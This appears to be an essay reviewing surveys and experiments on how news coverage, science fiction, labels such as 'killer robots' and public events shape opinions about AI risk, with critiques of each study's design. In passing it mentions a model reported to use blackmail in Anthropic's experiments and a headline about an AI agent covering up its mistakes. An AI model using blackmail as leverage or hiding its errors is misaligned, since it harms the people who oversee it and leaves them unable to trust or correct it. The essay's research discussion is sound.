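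The samples exaggerate the contrast to some degree. Kelley and colleagues used online panels, which overrepresent city dwellers in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and they warn that Indian panels are known for socially desirable answers. Even so, the broad pattern has lasted. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, reported by Diego-Rosell (2026) in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, although Western countries expressed high levels of worry. Accounts of public fear that rely only on American polls therefore describe one of the more worried countries.

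### News readers and science fiction fans

Kelley and colleagues also asked people where they had learned about AI. Social media was the most common source (45 percent), followed by television reports (42 percent) and films or television shows (40 percent). Only 13 percent mentioned using a product with AI in it. One American respondent said of science fiction that "It ALWAYS ends badly" and could not understand how anybody who knew the genre could still be optimistic.

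People say they learn about AI from fiction, and some of them are evidently sincere. To find out whether viewing habits are linked to particular beliefs, researchers have to measure both.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues ran focus groups and an online survey of Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They found that people's knowledge of AI was patchy. People who thought that films and shows depict AI realistically were more inclined to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or spies on people. Fiction may have shaped these ideas, but people who already expected a robot apocalypse may also have been more likely to find films such as *The Terminator* realistic.

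The most informative study of this kind, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. In the first round, respondents were asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer, such as "robots" or "computers". About 13 percent described a technology out of control or otherwise frightening, which the researchers call a Pandora's box frame, and 9 percent described progress. In news coverage from those months, progress was the more common frame, appearing in 55 percent of stories, compared with 33 percent for Pandora's box.

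Another 11 percent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 of the 1,936 people, or under 2 percent, named the Terminator or Skynet. This suggests that the film isn't constantly on everyone's mind, but a single text box captures only the first thought, and a picture of a metal skull might remind more people of it.

People who followed technology news were more likely than others to mention progress and to mention Pandora's box. Watching science fiction predicted neither. Fans of the genre mentioned science fiction more often, but those who mentioned it were no more or less supportive of AI than everyone else.

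Brewer and colleagues then looked at changes in support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4. People who followed technology news almost every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than those who rarely did. Science fiction viewing on its own made no difference. It mattered only in combination with other habits:

| Predicted support for AI in the second survey | Seldom watches science fiction | Often watches science fiction |
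|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Often follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Often talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news were unusually favourable, and fans who talked a lot about technology with friends and family were unusually hostile. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly cheerful news made the menacing films look far-fetched, whereas people talked more about the menacing films because they are more fun to discuss. Nobody recorded the conversations, so this explanation is untested. Adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5 to 49.3 percent. The pattern needs to be found in a second sample before researchers base a theory on it.

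Questioning people twice is an improvement because it lets researchers compare people who started out with the same opinion, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Three survey questions measure support for AI only roughly, so two people with the same score in March may have differed in how much they supported it. If the more supportive one also read more technology news, some of that existing difference will look like a change by autumn. The study also asked about technology news in general, and it dates from 2020, when coverage was mostly favourable. If news use moves people towards the prevailing tone of the news, the same habit could have the opposite effect in a year when coverage is mostly negative.

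### Why robot fans like robots

Similarly, in research on robots, the preliminary link between watching robot films and liking robots may exist only because people who already like robots choose the films. People who find robots creepy would skip the films and so not see how many friendly robots are in them.

Age could produce the same correlation even if the films had no effect. In a hypothetical sample, 80 of 100 younger people and 20 of 100 older people watch a lot of robot films. Regardless of what they watch, 70 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group like robots. Among the 100 heavy viewers, 62 would then like robots (56 younger people and six older ones), compared with 38 of the 100 light viewers.

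Researchers can address this by comparing people of the same age, and Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, religion and politics, among other things. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured. A childhood spent taking radios apart, for example, might lead to both an interest in science fiction and a liking for machines, and surveys rarely ask about it.

A positive correlation between viewing and liking robots can even hide a harmful effect. Suppose a fan of films about killer androids would have rated robots 8 out of 10 without the films, but rates them 7 after years of watching. A neighbour who never watches such films rates robots 5. A survey would correctly show that the fan likes robots more than the neighbour does, even though the films lowered the fan's rating. Showing a film to randomly chosen people avoids this problem, at least for the effects of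 a single film.

Surveys also struggle to measure the effect of the most famous stories, because almost everybody knows them. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Even those 19 percent have probably seen the Terminator's metal skull in a newspaper. If *The Terminator* has made the whole population slightly more afraid of AI, people who saw it and people who didn't may give similar answers, so comparing them will show no effect.

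## Experiments with news texts

Critics of extinction warnings often claim that people who hear too much about the end of humanity will care less about the harm AI is doing now. Survey experiments can test this because they assign texts to readers at random.

### Does extinction distract?

The distraction hypothesis became prominent soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. That June, an editorial in *Nature* compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and said the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

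In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature* with a rule from risk management that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price treats this as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species, which means people should take extinction seriously even if they think it unlikely.

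An obvious objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything, as long as someone can imagine a big enough disaster. Price replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. That is true of many published estimates, but it won't persuade critics who think experts make the numbers up.

The rule doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, which is about whether readers actually care about both kinds of risk. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both, but concedes that time and money are limited.

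Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, one about present harms and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups.

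Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, or how significant the outcomes would be if they happened. The table shows the differences between the group that read about extinction and the group that read nothing. An asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
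|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability for existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability for immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the last four rows should be full of minus signs. There is one.

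The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because that many will produce some striking results by luck. The drop of 0.42 was clearly significant before the correction, but afterwards its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is little reason to dismiss the drop. A better reason to doubt it is that it didn't reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate more statements.

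The drop was also in answers to a specific question, how significant a harm would be if it occurred. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate a lesser harm lower by comparison, without caring any less about it.

The effect on beliefs about catastrophe is better established, but it is small. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step while the other three don't change. It is about 6 percent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale in the same study, the rise was only about 3 percent of the range and wasn't significant after correction. The worrying drop of 0.42 is under 5 percent of its scale's range, so it is proportionally smaller than the rise of 0.25.

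Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include the end of humanity. Perhaps they rated misinformation and job losses so high that the scale left little room above them, or perhaps they didn't take the statements about catastrophe entirely literally.

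The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which worry about extinction displaces worry about bias. They are weaker evidence about news, because the comparison group read nothing, whereas on a front page a story about extinction may replace one about biased mortgage software. If stories about present harms make people more concerned about those harms, readers who get an extinction story instead miss that effect. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms would measure the loss. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between two kinds of regulator would also be a stricter test than ratings, because they would have to choose.

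### "Think" and "process"

Critics of anthropomorphic language also assume that it affects how readers think about AI. When Fox Business wrote that Claude "isn't afraid to use" blackmail, a critic would expect the wording to make readers credit the model with a mind, or blame it instead of the company that made it.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this question with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages of articles explaining either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of articles had a human-sounding version and a plain one. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which in the plain version became "the mechanisms behind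 them".

Before and after reading, people answered questions about whom to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The articles' wording made little difference. For example, readers of each version of the articles on language models became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale.

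The researchers summarized the evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the data fit "no effect" about 4 to 9 times better than "some effect" on 12 of the 13 measures. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

These factors depend on how big an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. For the main analysis, the researchers assumed that wording, if it mattered, would typically shift answers by about half a point on a five-point scale, which is a large effect for changing a few verbs. With each technology taken separately, 17 of 26 comparisons then favoured no effect by a factor of 3 or more. When the researchers halved the assumed effect, only five did. Hou and colleagues call their results "generally consistent" across these assumptions, which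 overstates the consistency. The study is good evidence that human-sounding wording has no large immediate effect, but weak evidence about small effects, which the researchers accept may exist.

The wording was also mild. People commonly say that chatbots "think" and "understand", and nearly nine in ten participants had already used one, so a few pages of careful prose were unlikely to undo the habit. The experiment didn't test human verbs that also accuse the AI of wrongdoing, as in a headline such as "AI agent covered up its own mistakes".

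### The danger packet

Another 97 people in the same study read excerpts from three alarming texts: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiments. Their view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points more negative on the five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32.

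Hou and colleagues judged the danger packet only by the change from before to after, without comparing it with the other packets. Anything else that changed answers between the two rounds of questions would count as an effect of the reading. Leaving out the comparison probably made the effect look too small, because readers of the other four packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.05 to 0.13. The gap between them and readers of the danger packet was therefore about half a point.

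The omission matters more for fear of losing control. Agreement that people may lose control of AI fell by 0.14 after the danger packet, which is surprising because people had just spent about 20 minutes reading about that risk. But the statements they judged had changed from mild ones before the reading, such as that AI can influence opinions, to stark ones afterwards, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more in the other four groups, by between 0.29 and 0.75, so the danger packet may well have made people more afraid of losing control, with the starker statements hiding the effect.

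In this part of the study, people wrote a few sentences about a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. The researchers report "strong evidence" that those who had read about dangers used more human terms afterwards. That claim should not be repeated, because the Bayes factor was 2.671 and an appendix to the same paper counts anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

### Progress and Pandora's box

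The danger packet suggests that a text's subject matters more than whether its verbs sound human. Other experiments have varied the content more directly, giving some people good news about AI and others bad news.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, varied what 1,936 American adults read about AI in a March 2020 survey. One group read a "progress" sentence, which said that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Average support for AI, on a 0 to 4 scale, was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence.

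The groups ranked in the expected order, but only the difference between the highest and lowest, 0.18, was statistically significant. A randomly chosen person from the progress group would be keener on AI than one from the Pandora's box group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. Neither sentence measurably changed people's views compared with not reading it.

The survey also tested pictures, which is useful because newspapers often put the Terminator beside articles on AI safety. Some people saw a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, and others saw friendly robots, the logos and devices of virtual assistants, or no picture. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, only in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the progress sentence came with Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the Pandora's box sentence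 came with the film villains.

That gap of about half a point is the most quotable result, but it likely overstates the effect. It compares the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, with roughly 120 people in each. Even if neither words nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The combination of text and picture did pass a statistical test, so there is probably some real effect.

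The brevity of the treatment, a sentence in a questionnaire, may not explain the weak results, because a forerunner of the study used whole articles and found even less. In *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis, students read articles with one frame, both or neither. The only visible effect was that the article with both frames left readers with stronger positive emotions. Apparently some people feel more positive about a technology when a writer admits that it has problems.

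In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 Germans a short newspaper article about robots that work beside people in factories. The articles were overtly positive or negative. In one pair, the positive version said a study predicted that serious injuries would fall by 30 percent, and the negative version said they would rise by 30 percent.

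Readers rated the positive and negative articles very differently, but their opinions of the robots differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read a positive article gave the robots 60.0 for overall value, compared with 56.8 among those who had read a negative one. For benefits, the scores were 64.8 and 62.8. The gap was small even though the negative article said the robots would injure more workers. The article was made up, and readers may have suspected this. Every participant read an article, so nobody can tell whether the good news raised opinions or the bad news lowered them.

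The study also reports that negative articles raised "perceived risks", but the score it gives is lower after negative articles (55.8) than after positive ones (61.4). The individual questions show that people who read negative articles felt less safe, so the scores appear to be mislabeled and to measure perceived safety.

This undermines the study's more ambitious conclusion, that after bad news a high risk becomes a "dealbreaker" that benefits can't offset. The conclusion rests on a negative interaction between benefits and "risks". If the risk score is really a safety score, the interaction instead means that benefits count for more when a robot seems dangerous. The small shifts in opinion don't depend on which way the score runs.

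### Does bad news about AI help journalism?

In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) expected that news about convincing AI fakes would lead people to value reporters who check facts. In June 2023 they gave 658 Dutch adults an article in the style of a well-known news site. Five groups read about generative AI, each in a different version: neutral, alarmist, reassuring, focused on gains, or focused on losses. The sixth group read about older people in the labour market.

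Instead, the alarmist article lowered trust in journalism by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and the article about losses lowered it by 0.35 points, both compared with the article about older workers. Readers didn't plan to use more journalism, and they didn't care more about journalistic principles such as checking facts. The articles also had no significant effect on how sure people were when they judged whether news pictures were genuine, although the theory was that alarm would make people unsure what was real and that they would turn to journalists to find out.

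The experiment doesn't show that alarmist reporting damages trust while calmer reporting leaves it intact, because the five AI articles did not differ significantly from one another. Two of them differed significantly from the article about older workers and three didn't, but with only about 110 people in each group, that could happen by chance even if all five had similar effects. Perhaps any article about AI fakes lowers trust a little.

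The order of the questions may have contributed to the gap. Before rating journalism, everyone judged four captioned news pictures, two of which were AI-generated. People who had just read a warning about fakes could then feel fooled by something that looked like news. The pictures alone can't explain the gap, since every group saw them, but they may have made the warnings more effective than they would be in everyday life.

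Dobber and colleagues suggest that people don't sharply distinguish journalism from everything else they see online, so a warning about one also affects how they view the other. If that is right, it is a problem for news organisations, which can hardly stop reporting on fakes. The result needs repeating with larger groups before editors act on it.

### An evening at Harvard

A study of a live event reported larger numbers than most of these experiments, but its design was much weaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

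In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after an evening event. Asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies proceed largely unimpeded, the respondents gave a median estimate of 50 percent before the event and 70 percent after.

Much of that jump comes from how the question was asked. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median could only move by whole ranges, so it rose 20 points when a fairly small number of people moved up. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher estimate afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change.

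People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the idea that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before, though ten experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

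There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after a talk on another subject. They had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, and some may have raised theirs out of politeness or because they could tell what the survey was for. About 180 people attended, and fewer than half are in the analysis. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. One of the two authors was also the speaker, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

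The audience was unusual as well. Before the talk, its median estimate was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. People who choose to attend a talk about everyone dying are not a representative sample of the public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems but still conclude that an event of this kind can "meaningfully shift risk perceptions", which is probably true. They could have measured the size of the shift by admitting a random half of the people who wanted to come and surveying both groups that night.

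### Concrete harms or extinction?

People who want stricter rules for AI often disagree about what to tell the public. Some think they should talk about fraud, bias and lost jobs, but not extinction.

A campaign about immediate harms has some advantages. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people already considered these harms more likely than existential ones, so the campaign wouldn't have to begin by convincing anyone that they exist. Reporters can also check a story about an immediate harm, such as a wrongful arrest. Bingaman and colleagues cite research on nanotechnology suggesting that frames work better when they describe specific risks to individuals than broad risks to everyone.

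What people already believe doesn't reliably predict what will change their minds. A reader who already rates their concern about misinformation at 9 out of 10 can't become much more concerned, while one who has never thought about losing control of AI can. The Harvard newcomers may be an example. The experiments have found no consistent sign that talk of extinction makes people care less about other risks. Such an effect would make the argument for leaving extinction out much stronger.

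None of the experiments described here isolates which kind of message works better. The Pandora's box sentence mentioned disrupted lives and the end of humanity in the same breath. The danger packet mixed catastrophic risks with blackmail and with Hinton's fear of an internet full of false information. Either could have worked because of its concrete parts, its apocalyptic parts or both. (Labels such as "killer robots" raise a similar question, and researchers have tested those separately.)

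A fair comparison would use the same remedy in both articles. One group could read that biased loan software makes independent audits necessary, and another that the risk of extinction makes them necessary, in articles of equal length and quality. A month later, the researchers would ask both groups, and a third that had read neither article, whether they support audits and how much they would pay for them. If the loan article had the larger effect, campaigners who want audits would have a practical reason to prefer it, though people who believe extinction is a serious possibility might still think they should say so.

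Some message research has the more modest aim of helping people understand what AI is. In tests for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21 percent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed after the test. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious. Together with the weak results for human-sounding verbs, this hints that explaining how a system works may influence readers more than removing "thinks" from an article. However, the two studies measured different things, and people who know that a system detects patterns can still fear what it does with them.

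### How far the results reach

The studies used different scales, so the changes are easier to compare as a share of each scale's full range.

| Comparison | Answer | Change | Random comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sounding or plain articles on language models (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | 0.0% | Yes |
| Positive or negative article (Brauner and colleagues) | Value of factory robots | 3.2% | Yes |
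| Progress or Pandora's box sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | 4.5% | Yes |
| Extinction headlines or none (Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3, five-point scale) | AI's capability for existential harm | 6.3% | Yes |
| Alarmist or unrelated article (Dobber and colleagues) | Trust in journalism | 7.3% | Yes |
| Before and after the Harvard event (Kestin and Soares) | Chance of extinction or similar | 6.4% | No |
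| Before and after the danger packet (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | 10.0% | No |

The effects in the table aren't a ranking, because opinions about factory robots may be easier or harder to change than opinions about human survival. The effects are modest, however. The measured change in opinion was about as large after an hour in a lecture hall as after five headlines.

Real news might have larger or smaller effects than the texts in these experiments. Participants read more carefully than people usually read the news. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, whereas someone scrolling on a phone may read only part of a headline. This would make the experiments overstate the effect of a single story. But each experiment took place in one sitting, while a person who followed the news in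 September 2026 saw the same warning dozens of times. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the warning.

Many participants had also seen the warnings long before the experiment began. If earlier coverage had already raised their fears, five more headlines would have added little, and the experiment would show a small effect even if the coverage as a whole had a large one.

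Participants in some of these experiments were not typical of the public. Hoes and Gilardi recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questions, as did Hou and colleagues. Only 7 percent of the participants in Hou and colleagues' study were over 60, an age group that includes some of the heaviest viewers of television news. The progress and Pandora's box experiment used a nationally representative sample, and its effects were no larger. Probably few participants in any of these studies were legislators, but researchers have also run experiments on legislators.

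A more serious limit is that the researchers measured all the reported effects in a single session and did not check a week later whether they had lasted. A shift of a quarter of a point would matter very little if it faded within days, but might matter a good deal if it lasted until an election.

Most participants also read only one side. In September 2026, someone who read Jacob Coxon's warning on Wednesday could read by the following Monday that the president considered the whole thing a hoax. The closest match in the experiments is the group that read both of Bingaman's sentences. Its support for AI (2.55) was between the levels in the two groups that read only one sentence, and was not clearly different from the level among people who read nothing.

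## Experiments with fiction and labels

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Critics think the phrase gets its force from films. Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics". Researchers can easily test whether the phrase scares people by using it with some survey respondents and not others. Films are harder to test because they last an hour and a half, which is too long for a survey that takes a few minutes.

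### The label

The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the phrase "killer robots" on 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets. Half the sample read a version about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". She also asked about support for a campaign, which she called either a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

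Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 percent of the whole sample strongly opposed them. Most also supported a campaign for a ban. The wording made almost no difference to either answer. But with 500 people in each group, a difference has to reach about six percentage points to be statistically significant, so the test rules out a large effect but not a small one.

The average could also have hardly changed because the label frightened some people and made others laugh. A reader of the blog objected that comic-book language makes a serious issue easier to belittle. Carpenter had considered both reactions. She added that people in the campaign said the label was mainly meant to attract journalists, and that it seemed to have worked. A label can therefore help set the agenda by getting more stories written, even if it doesn't make readers more opposed.

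### Reminding people of films

Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, then ran an experiment on the films themselves, which they describe on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had just been thinking about science fiction, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

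| Comparison | Result | Did chance decide who was in which group? |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" or a neutral term | No significant difference | Yes |
| Film question first or last | No significant difference | Yes |
| Many science fiction films seen, or few | Heavy viewers more opposed to the weapons | No |
| Film question first or last, among heavy viewers only | More opposed when the film question came first | Yes for the order, no for the viewing |

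The label result probably shouldn't count as a second confirmation, because the two reports may be about the same survey. Both describe 1,000 Americans, and the later one mentions an "earlier exploratory analysis" with the same finding.

Young and Carpenter describe "a strong effect among the subculture of science fiction fans". Chance decided which fans saw the film question first, so the question itself presumably made them more opposed to the weapons. But the experiment didn't randomly assign who was a fan. People who have seen every *Terminator* film may also read more about technology or trust the military less, and a list of films about machines could bring those opinions to mind. The experiment therefore can't show that years of watching science fiction turned anyone against the weapons, or that it made fans sensitive to the film question.

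The result for fans is also less secure than the others because it comes from a small part of the sample. Half of the respondents reported their viewing only after answering questions about killer machines, which may have reminded some of them of robot films they had seen.

The two null results have a different weakness. Young and Carpenter conclude that fiction has no measurable effect on the rest of the population, but they tested the effect of reminding people of fiction. If most people already think of the Terminator when they hear about a weapon that picks its own targets, reminding them adds nothing. Like the surveys of viewing habits, the experiment can't detect an influence that nearly everyone shares.

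Young and Carpenter also argue from people's explanations of their views in their own words, which gave moral and tactical reasons and very rarely mentioned science fiction. This is weak evidence, since someone influenced by a film would be unlikely to name it as a reason. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), warned that moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words. He also pointed out that some people oppose autonomous weapons simply because they oppose weapons, which is a reason not to apply these results to AI in general.

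According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to the weapons in Carpenter's survey was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. These groups seem unlikely to be the ones most influenced by a frightening name or a film.

Information about what the weapons would do seems to matter more than their name. Horowitz asked a version of Carpenter's question but told some people to assume the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition depends on the context. Carpenter, who describes Horowitz's experiment in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), thought these assumptions tilted the answers in the weapons' favour, which Horowitz denied. Carpenter has a point, but if the label had worked as its critics fear,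 it would have tilted the answers too.

### A film about a helpful robot

A few researchers have shown people a whole film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has nothing to do with robots and is about a man who says he is building a time machine.

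Appel and colleagues expected the robot film to give viewers a clearer idea of what a humanlike care robot is. Viewers would then feel that such robots fitted in with their own lives and principles, which would make them more willing to buy or use one. The students answered questions on five-point scales straight after the film and again online about two weeks later.

| Link | Straight after | Two weeks later | Kind of evidence |
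|---|---|---|---|
| Robot film → clearer idea of care robots | +1.00 | +0.97 | Randomized |
| Each extra point of clarity → robots fit the viewer's principles | +0.38 | +0.39 | Correlation |
| Each extra point of fit → willingness to use a robot | +0.79 | +0.85 | Correlation |
| Robot film → willingness to use a robot, overall | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.12 (not significant) | Randomized |

The first link is well supported. The change was a full point on a five-point scale, far larger than in most of the news experiments. It was still present two weeks later, which is a short follow-up, but the news experiments had no follow-up at all, even the next day. The result is a little less impressive because one statement on the scale was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just watched a robot do such chores for an hour and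 a half.

Multiplying the three links gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79, or about 0.30. Appel and colleagues conclude from this that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology. But students who watched the film were not significantly more willing to use a robot than the other students. If the steps in the chain raised willingness by 0.30 and the total rise was only 0.16, something else about the film must have lowered it. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a care robot also puts some people off, which seems quite likely.

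The second and third links are correlations between answers the same students gave in the same questionnaire. A student who liked gadgets before the film might have a clear idea of robots, approve of them and want one. The last two scales also overlap heavily, since someone who agrees that robot care is "in line with my principles" will naturally say they can imagine using it.

There were so few students that the overall effect straight after the film could plausibly have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds. They watched in only a few groups, of 5 to 18 each, so one lively audience could have affected many of the answers. *Robot and Frank* is also a warm film, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about a dangerous invention might have had a more negative effect.

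Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, introduced 75 people to a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story, some read a leaflet about the robot and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. The leaflet group makes this a better test than most, because it suggests that the story had an effect that plain information did not. Each group had only about 25 people, though.

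People may view a robot less favorably when they know it is fictional. In one experiment in *Attitudes toward robots*, a doctoral thesis (Naneva, 2021), some participants believed that certain robots were real and others believed that the same robots were fictional. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes to them and to robots in general. The two groups did not differ in their implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that people may not notice or admit to. In a second experiment, which used pictures of fictional and real robots, participants showed a preference for the real ones in their implicit attitudes but not in the attitudes they reported. This inconsistency makes the results hard to interpret. The comparisons also do not show whether fiction lowered people's opinions or reality raised them.

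### Writing the story oneself

A newer method puts the participant into the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing about their own lives after an imagined problem, while an AI system suggested how to continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the problem was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites that had disrupted daily life. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

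Writing made both risks feel closer than reading did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The effect on policy opinions was less consistent. A randomly chosen writer would be more supportive of satellite security than a randomly chosen reader about 65 times in 100, but more supportive of science funding only about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The writers' support for science funding was also not significantly higher than that of people who had written about something unrelated.

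Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. But in the second experiment they measured opinions with seven sliders instead of two questions, so the subject may not account for the whole difference.

Neither story was about AI, but the study is useful here because it separates feeling that a risk is close from wanting something done about it. The stories tended to have larger effects on people who knew little about the issue. Almost everyone knows the AI takeover plot, so another story about it might have less effect than a first story about satellites.

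Fiction can also have unexpected effects on opinion. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, none of them about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action but did not lower their trust in politics.

### Fear, or words for it

Experiments give little support to the common claim that fiction makes the public afraid of AI, but they have hardly tested it. Reminders of films did not change Americans' views on average, and Bingaman and colleagues found no clear effect from pictures of the Terminator and Ultron shown on their own, possibly because some people did not recognise them. None of these studies had participants watch *The Terminator* in full. A proper test would randomly assign people to watch that film, a film about a friendly AI or one without any AI, and ask them a month later how likely they think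 a catastrophe is and what they want governments to do.

There is better evidence that fiction makes machines familiar, at least when the fiction is friendly. The robot film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, and the short story made a strange robot less eerie. But the film did not change the students' willingness to use a robot, which shows that familiarity is not the same as approval. Both studies were also about robots with bodies, which are easy to picture. A film may be less helpful for understanding an AI agent that edits a company's accounts.

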